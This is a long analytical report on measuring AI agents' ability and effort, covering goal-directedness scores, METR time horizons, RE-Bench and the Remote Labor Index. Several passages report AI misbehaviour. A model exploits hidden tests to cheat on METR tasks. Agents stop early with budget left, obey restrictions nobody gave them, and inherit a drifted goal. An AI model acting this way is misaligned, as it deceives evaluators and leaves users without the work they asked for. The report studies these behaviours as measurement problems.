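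Starace's GAIA study partly conflicts with that last finding. On the harder questions, Opus 4.7 already scored 56% in the ReAct harness, yet it gained 28 points with Planner-Actor-Rater's three roles. Sonnet 4.6 gained 22 points and Haiku 4.5 gained 19, again excluding the spoiled runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 gained 6 and 2 points, too little to rule out chance. On the easier questions, only Sonnet showed a clear benefit. The 45% figure is an average over the tasks and models in the Google study, and is evidently not a limit for every model.

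Despite the extra roles, the models made fewer tool calls with Planner-Actor-Rater than with ReAct, averaging 8.8 per attempt on the harder questions compared with 22.0. They also reached the right answer more often after a tool call went wrong, 57% of the time compared with 38%. Starace suggests that the rater may have caught errors and sent the work back, but did not test this, and the difference in tools may also have contributed.

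The harness in which the model only planned and then acted is a useful control because it had the same tools as Planner-Actor-Rater but no rater. Opus benefited about as much from it as from the three roles. Gemini was 11 points more accurate with it than with Planner-Actor-Rater, and each correct answer cost $0.23 instead of $0.41. Much of the apparent benefit of several roles may therefore come from planning before acting, which one agent can do alone.

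Adding a single specialised agent can help even without a full team. According to leaderboard figures that Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite, adding an agent that only searches the code raised scores on the original SWE-Bench Pro by about 2 points, enough to reverse the ranking of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

Outside controlled studies, teams of agents often get a larger total budget than the single agent they replace, so a better result may be due only to the larger budget. Five agents that use five times as many tokens should be compared with one agent that has five times the budget, or with five separate attempts and a verifier to choose among them. The Google study avoided this problem by fixing the budget, but comparing at a fixed budget doesn't measure how much time a team saves. If a job splits into five independent parts, five agents may finish it much sooner than one, even if they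 use more tokens and produce work that is no better.

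## Experiments that measure goal-directedness

The small model that stopped early in Wang and Huang's tests may have lacked the ability to do the tasks, or it may have had the ability and not used it. Its score would be the same in both cases, but a model that lacks the ability needs more training or better tools, while one that has it may only need a harness that makes it continue. To tell the cases apart, researchers need to estimate the model's ability from something other than the failed attempt.

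### Comparing a model with its own best

Everitt and colleagues get this estimate by testing the parts of a task separately. They then score goal-directedness as follows:

GD = (E[R_π] − E[R_π₀]) / (E[R_π*] − E[R_π₀])

Here π is the agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, and R is the total reward, such as the height of a finished tower. E is the average over many runs. The policy π₀ acts at random, and π* is the best policy available to an agent with the same abilities. A score of 1 means the agent did as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means it did no better than chance. A score above 1 would mean the researchers had underestimated its abilities.

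In the simplest task, the model has to build the tallest tower possible from two of several blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. Each measurement it takes is typically off by a tenth of the block's height, and averaging four measurements halves the error. Everitt and colleagues first test how well the model can measure by asking it only to estimate the height of one block, and they record its errors. A simulation then adds errors of that size to the true heights of the blocks, picks the two that appear tallest and records the tower's true height. The average over 10,000 rounds is the model's predicted best.

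In an invented example, suppose two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average. Model A measures well when that is its only task, so its predicted best is 16.8 cm, but its towers average 16.2 cm. It scores (16.2 − 15)/(16.8 − 15), or 0.67. Model B measures badly even when that is its only task, so its predicted best is only 16.2 cm. Its towers also average 16.2 cm, so it scores 1. Model A scores lower with equally tall towers because it did not use all of its ability.

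### What the block tests found

Three harder tasks use the same method. In the test of cognitive effort, the model is given the heights and has to divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible, which requires trying different arrangements. The planning task also requires the model to build the towers while one action in five goes wrong at random and one status message in five includes an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. The last task combines all of this with noisy measurement.

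Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the oldest being GPT-3.5 Turbo. They left out reasoning models, which kept inventing the environment's replies. No model was clearly using its full abilities on the two tasks that involved measuring, though the gap for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash was small enough that it could be due to chance. *GDM paper*, an online commentary on the study, puts both above 95% and GPT-4 above 70%, and calls the test mostly saturated.

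Every model measured less during larger jobs. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, noted that it should probably take several readings, and went ahead without them. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified arrangement, but did no better than other models when they had to choose the arrangement first.

To check whether models do worse on the full task simply because the conversation is longer, Everitt and colleagues took the Gemini models through the subtasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the full task, so length was not the main cause. The models also ranked similarly from task to task, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about a model.

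Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" made its towers slightly taller, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them shorter, with the clearest effects when there were five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model performed well below its predicted best. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar asymmetry in five models of about the same age. Prompts that called a task meaningless or futile reliably lowered performance and shortened answers, while incentives such as a promised $1,000 reward had mixed effects. But the futility prompt included the words "no point in trying hard", which a model could reasonably interpret as an instruction, so some of the drop in effort may have been obedience.

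The method depends on the model using its full ability in the subtasks. If it holds back there too, its predicted best is too low and its score too high. The score can also be too low. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, finds that competence at separate skills does not reliably combine into success at a whole task. Combining skills may itself be an ability, and if a model lacks it, the formula counts as unused some ability the model never had. This is less likely for the tasks with blocks, because Everitt and colleagues found that the models nearly always had the right general approach. However, on three of the tasks they had to warn the models that their first arrangement might not be the best.

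A model may also be pursuing something besides the assigned goal. Developers often train models to give short answers and finish quickly, so a model that stops after one reading may be doing what its training rewarded.

### Do newer agents stop too early?

The models in the block tests are well over a year old, and there seem to be no published scores on this measure for the leading models of late 2026. Newer studies record when agents stop, but this is weaker evidence because none of them calculates how well the agent could have done.

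*SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 1,050 simulated business tasks in areas such as finance, logistics and manufacturing. The researchers made tasks longer by linking more activities together. They measured length by the amount of text that passes through the tools in a successful run, which ranged from about 64,000 tokens to a million. The average share of goals completed fell from 90.4% on the shortest tasks to 46.8% on the longest. The agents also gave up earlier. Among failed runs in which the agent submitted a final answer, the share with less than a quarter of the goals completed and over half the permitted tool calls unused rose from 2.4% to 54.0%.

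Low effort would produce that pattern, but ability also fell on longer tasks. Agents that failed a check passed it within seven more tries 87.9% of the time on the shortest tasks and 73.0% of the time on the longest. The harness also summarised the conversation once it reached 200,000 tokens, so on long tasks an agent may have lost track of how much work remained. If an agent wrongly believes it has finished, telling it to try harder may not help.

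Models differ widely in when they stop. In *WorldLeague* (2026), a test of physical tasks, a Gemini model had typically used 19% of its budget when it wrongly declared a task done, while Qwen, DeepSeek and OpenAI's Sol had typically used about 94% to 96%. Those three still failed most of their tasks, so persistence alone was not enough.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two research agents that could check their remaining time and money at any moment. Both finished with more than half of their budget for model calls unspent. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected the paper again. The study attributes the early stopping to poor calibration, since models learn from records of human work and may not have an accurate estimate of how much they can do in seven hours. It also mentions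 a leaderboard on which the testers of GPT-5.5 had to prompt the agent to continue each time it stopped early.

Ability is hard to separate from effort in realistic work, as a result from health care shows. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) contains 47 simulations of real cases in which somebody helps a patient get care, for instance by finding out which insurer pays for a walker. When two models were given a verified route through each case, their pass rates rose from 29.8% to 91.5% and from 44.0% to 97.2%. Both could evidently carry out the steps, but we can't tell from the pass rates whether they would have found the route by asking more people or didn't know how to look for it. In *OptionWorld* (2026), a test of personal assistants, agents failed for both kinds of reason. They lacked information, but they also neglected to follow up or retry, and they observed restrictions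 that nobody had given them. Reminders sometimes got the agents working again, but they still didn't finish in time.

Too much persistence can also hurt performance. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) repeats an experiment in which people fill fishing nets and tend to stay with their current net even after a different one becomes the better choice. GPT-5 stayed even longer than people did and filled fewer nets on average. By Everitt and colleagues' definition, an agent that sticks to a plan at the expense of its goal is less goal-directed.

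An agent that scores well on a short task may still drift from the goal it was given. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes a simulated hedge fund in which recent models kept to their assigned goal of maximising profit even under pressure to abandon it. When the same models took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued with the wrong goal. This is a risk for harnesses that pass work from one model to another.

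### What probes of a model's activations add

An agent can also fail because it is mistaken about its surroundings, even when it pursues its goal as well as it can. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* looks for such cases in the model's internal representations. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid with walls and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time. The whole map was visible, so the model didn't have to explore.

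The researchers first changed the surroundings. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference to the model's behaviour, as one would expect if it was heading for the goal and not following a habit such as moving right. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and got through in every run. But when the researchers removed the door and left the useless key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect the model had learned from games that keys are worth having.

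They then trained a probe, a small separate network that takes the model's internal activations and predicts what is in each square. It was right about 70% of the time, and on average placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions. The researchers calculated which moves would have been best if this decoded map were accurate. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one. A test of behaviour alone would count all of these as failures to pursue the goal, but the probe's results suggest that many came from an inaccurate internal representation of the grid.

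The 57.9% figure is probably too high. In an open grid, two of the four directions often lead towards the goal, so a wrong move will sometimes fit an inaccurate map by chance. In the most maze-like grids, where usually only one direction is correct, the figure was 37.4%, and a random direction would match an unrelated map about a quarter of the time. The real grid also predicted the model's moves better than the decoded grid did (about 87% compared with 82.5%), so the model must have been using information that the probe missed.

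A second probe tested for plans in the model's activations. It predicted the next five moves correctly in only 7.3% of cases from activations recorded just before the model began to reason, though guessing would succeed in about 0.1%. After the model had reasoned, accuracy on the next move alone rose from 41.5% to 66.5%, but the longer plan became harder to recover.

It is less certain that the model uses the information the probes find when it acts. The researchers replaced the model's activations with those from a grid where the goal or the agent had moved, and its choices changed only when they replaced the activations in every layer at once. The experiments are therefore only weak evidence that this information causes the behaviour it correlates with.

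### Goal-directedness as near-optimal behaviour

Other definitions don't estimate ability separately. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) bases its measure on how well we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it is pursuing a particular goal. This builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it does.

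The paper's example is a mouse with cheese on its left or right. Someone with no theory of how the mouse behaves gives each direction a probability of 0.5, and the natural logarithm of 0.5 is −0.69. If the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction that assumes it wants cheese gives that direction a probability of 0.8. The average logarithm is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. The improvement, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

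The measure allows for imperfect agents, since it covers every level of success a mouse might have, but it still gives better performers higher scores. Suppose the mouse has a poor sense of smell and can't do better than 80%. It scores 0.19 here, while Everitt and colleagues' formula would give it the full score of 1, because it does as well as its sense of smell allows. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69, the same as one that always goes to it, since its behaviour is just as predictable. MacDermott and colleagues note that putting a minus sign on the score in such cases would fix this. A clear advantage of their measure is that researchers can apply it to a range of possible goals when they don't know which one a system is pursuing.

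Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, measure how goal-directed a policy is by comparing two probabilities. The first is the probability of getting the policy by picking a reward at random and finding a nearly optimal policy for it. The second is the probability of getting it by picking a policy at random. The higher the first is relative to the second, the more goal-directed the policy is. They also give extra weight to policies that suit sparse rewards, which are available in only a few situations, because earning them requires planning ahead.

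Xu and Rivera trained classifiers to estimate these ratios, at first in artificial worlds with ten states, where policies that stayed in the same state tended to be random. For language models they needed a substitute, so they trained copies of Llama-2-7B on mathematics problems, grading either every token or only one token per text. A classifier learned to distinguish the two kinds of copy by their activations, and it still worked on copies trained with a second set of problems. This shows that the type of training leaves a detectable trace, but not that grading one token makes a model more goal-directed, which Xu and Rivera assume by analogy with sparse rewards.

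### Is the goal only in the observer's description?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any of these numbers describes the system itself, because the same behaviour fits many goals and the observer has to choose one before measuring anything. A mouse that runs to the cheese, for example, might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that nearly any system with inputs and outputs counts as goal-directed from some point of view, and that the choice between points of view is arbitrary.

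Looking inside a system may not settle whether it is pursuing a particular goal. Two systems can pursue the same goal with quite different internal workings, and a mouse might find cheese by searching only for something yellow. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then used a classifier to predict from the weights which task each network had learned. It did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against probes in general, because the grid study used activations recorded during the task instead of weights, and the goal's position could be recovered from them. But the goal was also in the prompt, so finding it in the activations shows that the model had registered the square, not that it was trying to reach it.

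The best reply is that the observer does choose the goal, but this doesn't make the result arbitrary. A train's speed depends on whether we measure it from the platform or from another train, and once we have chosen, there is a right answer. In the block tests, the researchers assign the goal, define success and publish the baseline. Whether a model takes fewer readings during a larger job is then a matter of fact.

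Attributing a goal also leads to predictions that can turn out wrong. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) gives the example of someone who wants to run a marathon and then also decides to avoid injury. We would expect that person to keep training but lengthen the runs more gradually. The useless key tested such a prediction. If reaching the goal square had been the only goal, the key should have made no difference.

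Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful in some settings. Their objection is strongest when nobody assigned the goal, such as when researchers want to know whether a model acquired lasting aims in training. It is much weaker when they want to know how fully an agent uses its abilities on a task a user gave it. For the same reason, none of these experiments settles whether a highly capable system needs goals of its own.

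### How much performance goes unused

The loss can be small on short tasks. In the invented tower example above, a model that scored 0.95 would fall short of its best by about a millimetre, and one that scored 0.70 by about half a centimetre. The loss can be much larger on long tasks, because an agent that stops a quarter of the way through gets no credit for the rest.

The closest to a direct estimate on longer work comes from Wang and Huang, whose small model scored 0.152 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, without most of Mingbird's checks. This drop includes both mistakes that the checks revealed and effort that the model had withheld, and it may be quite different for a model hundreds of times larger.

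To measure goal-directedness in current agents, researchers would have to test the parts of a long job separately, use those results to predict performance on the whole job, and then run the whole job twice. In the first run, the agent could stop whenever it chose. In the second, it would be sent back to work until the budget ran out. If the agent fell short in the first run but reached the predicted result in the second, it had been leaving ability unused. If it fell short in both, it probably couldn't coordinate the parts. Without that comparison, a low score from an agent that stopped early gives only a lower limit on what it could do with full effort.

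## Tests against people on timed tasks

Everitt and colleagues compared each agent with the best it could have done itself. Other researchers compare agents with people, and the best-known measure of this kind is METR's time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* because benchmark scores had no clear meaning outside the benchmark. Most people, however, have some idea of what a programmer can do in an hour.

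### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first measures how long each task takes people. It pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. It then rates each task by the geometric mean of the successful times, so a person who gives up after ten hours doesn't affect the rating. If three people finish a task in two, four and eight hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, or four hours. The ordinary average would be 4.7 hours, because the slowest time has more influence on it.

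METR then prepares the agent by trying the model on a small development set, choosing a harness that suits it and fixing any failures unrelated to its ability. It runs the agent six times on each task in a larger test set, within limits on time and tokens. Human reviewers check any runs that look like cheating, and METR normally counts confirmed cases as failures.

Each task now has a human time and a record of the agent's successes. METR fits a logistic curve to these, which gives the probability of success on a task of any length:

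p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes people. The researchers choose h and b to best fit the curve to the agent's successes and failures. When t equals h, the probability is 1/(1 + 1), so h is the 50% horizon. The value of b determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose h is four hours and b is 1. The curve predicts 67% success on two-hour tasks, 50% on four-hour tasks and 33% on eight-hour tasks. The 80% horizon is one hour, because at that length (t/h)^b is a quarter and 1/(1 + 0.25) is 0.8.

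The gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% and 80% horizons implies a b of about 1, while the much wider gap for Claude Opus 4.5 implies a b of about 0.6. A lower b makes the curve flatter, so Opus 4.5 should fail more often on short tasks and succeed more often on long ones than an agent with the same 50% horizon and a b of 1.

METR also calculates a confidence interval by repeatedly drawing a random sample of tasks and runs from its data, refitting the curve and recording the new horizon. A 95% interval covers the middle 95% of these results. It is wide when the horizon depends heavily on a few tasks.

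### What the number means

An agent's horizon describes how difficult a task it can do, measured by how long the task takes people. An agent with a two-hour horizon may work for less than two hours, since agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. This is partly because they look up fewer things and often write code in one go.

METR distinguishes a long task from a large amount of work. It would count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since 1,000 people could each do one. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

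The people METR pays have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended a university ranked in the world's top 100. But they are new to each task, whereas someone who already works on a program knows where to look for a fault and which repairs have failed before. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks with two hours of work by a new employee or a freelancer. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that some estimates have a specialist working up to ten times faster.

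These people also failed often. Ord noted that in METR's original data they completed only about half of the tasks rated at an hour and a half. A task's rating comes from the people who finished it, so an agent that succeeds on half of the tasks rated at five hours may be doing better than a typical recruit would. But some people may have given up on tasks they could have finished with more time, so their failures don't measure their ability exactly.

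The horizon also applies only to the kinds of task tested. In other fields, METR found similar exponential growth but different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so an eight-hour horizon in software doesn't mean an agent can do a day's work in every job.

### The record up to November 2026

In January 2026, METR published revised estimates for 14 models. The table shows five of them and a later estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

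| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 2 to 7 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
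| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The January figures predate METR's correction of its curve fitting in March, so those for the stronger models may be slightly high.

METR revised its estimates because it had changed the tasks. It added 73, removed 15 and updated 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and that for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although neither model had changed. METR moved to new testing software at the same time, but this seems to have mattered much less. On the new tasks, o3's horizon was 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with the new.

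The new tasks also made recent progress look faster. Between 2019 and 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every 196 days, or grew 3.6-fold a year. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days with the old tasks and 131 with the new ones. For those released since 2024, it was 109 days with the old tasks and 89 with the new ones, which is about 10-fold and 17-fold growth a year. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so part of the faster growth comes from the choice of tasks.

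METR can't tell where the curve falls to 50% without tasks that the best agents fail. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged set as nearly saturated. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in it, which explains why its interval reaches 66 hours. David Rein, a METR researcher whom Lee quotes, wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

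METR published new results on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, the update includes more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the earlier ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

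### Work that needs judgement

In one of the new tasks, models designed AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the evaluation designs useful, but also that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. These accounts are hard to reconcile, though they could both be true if the bar is lower than the standard for an evaluation METR would use. Either way, models have become better at this work, but the evidence doesn't show that they can do it dependably.

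An agent that designs an evaluation has no test suite to check whether it has succeeded. Its program may run without errors but measure nothing useful, and researchers may discover this only after trying the evaluation on several models. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the treatment of cheating

Even on tasks that software can grade, the grading rules can determine the result. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on METR's set of 228 tasks and detected more cheating than from any other public model it had tested in the same ReAct harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. On one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, the model extracted hidden source code that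 described the expected answer.

| How METR counted the runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Excluding the runs with cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that best distinguish strong agents. That left little data to constrain the upper end of the curve, and the interval extended to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

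Each of these rules can misstate the model's ability. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model finishes the task without cheating, but may underestimate what it can do, since it might have solved some tasks honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. Counting cheating as success credits the model for using faults that exist only in the test. Leaving out the runs where the model cheated would be fair if it cheated at random, but makes it look more capable than it is if it cheats mainly on tasks it can't solve.

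METR didn't consider any of the three estimates robust. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of the leading models, based on OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before publication, though METR states that the review didn't change its conclusions. METR also notes that the prompt and the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. An evaluator could therefore get a different horizon for the same model and tasks by rewriting the instructions.

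### Objections to the chart

METR's chart of time horizons against release dates is one of the best-known pictures of AI progress, and it has drawn several kinds of criticism. The writer Nathan Witkin objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR has timed too few people. The second objection is strongest for long tasks, because METR had human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. Timing people on tasks this long is expensive. Having two people each attempt 50 tasks of 32 hours would take 3,200 hours of work, or $480,000 at $150 an hour.

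ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to see how uncertainty in the human times affects them. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. GPT-5's horizon of about three and a half hours could then be as short as an hour and a half or as long as eight hours.

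The trend is more reliable because an error that makes every task look twice as long also doubles every model's horizon, leaving the rate of growth unchanged. But if METR had given the harder tasks to more able people, those tasks would look too short compared with the easy ones, and the chart would understate growth. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

Human time may also be an uneven scale of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rises roughly with the logarithm of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Much of the rise from GPT-4's four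 minutes to the 40 minutes that Lee reports for o1 fell within the 2-to-30-minute range. The later growth to several hours represents a larger gain in ability than growth by the same multiple did earlier.

METR largely agrees with Witkin's other complaint, that its tasks are unlike ordinary work. It calls them much "cleaner" than real jobs, which tend to involve other people and results that software can't score. Agents did worse on messier tasks in its original study, and in later work their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. METR defends self-contained tasks as fair to agents and people alike, since neither has any background knowledge of the project. But employees normally do have that knowledge, so the comparison leaves out one of their advantages. Naam calculates 80% horizons of only about 16 minutes from OpenAI's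 records of its own research work and nine minutes from Google's.

AI companies may also be training models on the same kinds of task that METR uses. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models at the time, and that most were machine-learning jobs or cybersecurity contests. OpenAI had openly trained its Codex models for such work. With so few tasks, solving one or two more could raise the horizon considerably. METR found similar growth in other fields, so this kind of training is less likely to explain the whole trend, but it could still inflate a particular model's horizon.

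The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus criticises the chart for its low standard of reliability. An agent that fails half the time is of little use where mistakes are serious and hard to detect. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects the 99% horizon to grow at about the same rate as the 50% and 80% horizons, since those two have followed very similar trends.

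This reply is about growth, but a user needs to know the level, which the existing curve can't show. For Opus 4.5, the formula with a b of about 0.6 gives a 99% horizon of under ten seconds. An occasional failure on an easy task can lower the curve this much, so the figure is poor evidence of what the agent can do reliably. Someone who needs 99% reliability has to test the agent many times on the work in question.

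### Progress for the same time or money

Time horizons are based on whether an agent finishes a task, but in open-ended work people also want to know how much the result improves with more effort. METR studied this in 2024 with RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering problems in machine learning, such as making a program run faster. Each solution gets a score that can keep rising, rather than a pass or fail. METR compared agents with 61 specialists, who made 71 eight-hour attempts.

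With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the people. With eight hours, the people scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours spread over several attempts, people scored twice as high as the best agent. The models tested are now two years old, so the budgets at which people overtook them don't apply to current agents. But the result shows that a comparison at a single time budget can mislead, because whether people or agents score higher can depend on the budget.

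An hour of work costs different amounts for an agent and a person, and either may also need expensive computing for experiments. In 2026, METR proposed a measure called the "expenditure horizon" that puts all these costs in dollars. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes it as the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person only when the budget is smaller than that.

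METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public project in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and METR's study, 82 improvements had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the work behind each improvement. Both methods produced an estimate of about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. The two contributors said most of the time went into ideas that failed.

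Six models then worked on the project separately, each starting from the version that held the record in March 2026 and spending up to $10,000 per run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be random variation. GPT-5.5 improved the speed by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. Based on METR's estimate of human costs, people would improve it by about 4% for $10,000.

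The speedrun's maintainer thought about 70% of the models' ideas could in principle go into the project, although many were not very original. However, extra spending improved the agents' results less than it would have improved people's.

The dollar figures depend heavily on the estimate of human costs, which METR regards as very uncertain. If an agent reaches a 1% gain early and then stops improving, its expenditure horizon is the amount people would need to spend for the same gain. Raising that estimate from $2,500 to $5,000 would therefore double the horizon with no change in the agent's performance. The starting point may also have put the agents at a disadvantage. METR's human estimate draws on the project's whole history, but the agents started after volunteers had already found most of the gains. If recent improvements cost people more than earlier ones did, the true horizons would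 be higher.

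## Professional work judged by people

METR could grade most of its tasks with software, but automated tests can't measure whether an advertisement looks professional. For such work, researchers have people compare an agent's work with a professional's, or with what an employer would accept.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index is a set of 240 freelance projects that professionals had already completed. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025) for the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. According to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page, the researchers collected 550 projects from 358 freelancers on the job platform Upwork, then removed those that were incomplete, hard to reproduce or below professional quality. They also excluded work that requires physical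 labour, direct contact with a client or a long wait for results.

Each project includes a written brief, the client's files, the freelancer's finished work, and a record of the time and price. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the mean time was 28.9 hours. In one project, the client wants an existing engagement ring redrawn with a marquise-cut stone, as a 3D model with realistic images in two colours of gold. In another, the client supplies a voiceover and wants a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company.

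Judges compare the agent's files with the freelancer's and decide whether the agent's work satisfies the brief at least as well, so that a reasonable client would accept it. Three people judge each project and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass, with no credit for partly finished work. Scale AI reports 94.4% agreement between judges, but high agreement is easy to reach when nearly every project fails. Two judges who each passed 3% of projects at random would agree about 94% of the time.

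The standard is also one freelancer's work, from a collection that the researchers had already filtered for quality. A second freelancer would probably fall short of it on some projects, and Scale AI doesn't say how often, so we can't assume that people would score 100%.

In October 2025, a panel of 40 judges accepted 2.5% of the work by Manus, the best agent (Jones, *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*, 2025). The table shows how the best acceptance rate rose after that, with the number of accepted projects calculated from the rates.

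| Agent | Harness | Spending cap per project | Accepted, of 240 | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | Its own | $30 | 6 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Cowork | Not given | 10 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex with a critic | $50 | 15 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code with a critic | $50 | 20 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Code with a critic | $150 | 38 | 15.8% |

Fable 5's initial rate of 16.1% was based on only 218 projects because the US government restricted access to the model before the researchers could evaluate the rest, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives a revised rate of 15.8%. If we treat the projects as a random sample of such work, the 95% interval is about 12% to 21%. Scale AI's leaderboard lists no model newer than Fable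 5.

The last three agents in the table had a much better set-up than Manus. In 2025 the researchers ran most agents from a command line or through a simulated desktop. For the newer models, the Center for AI Safety used the companies' own coding harnesses, added a tool for operating graphical programs, and supplied a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications. Each agent had up to 24 hours per project. A second agent, the critic, inspected the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it until the critic accepted it or the money ran out. The Center added the critic because agents tended to overrate their own work, and found that it improved the results.

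The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% therefore reflects better models, a better harness and a larger budget. Running Opus 4.6 in the new set-up would help separate these effects, but the Center reports no such run. The comparison between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 is more direct because both used Claude Code with a critic. Fable 5's cap was three times as high, but the Center raised it because the model's tokens cost more.

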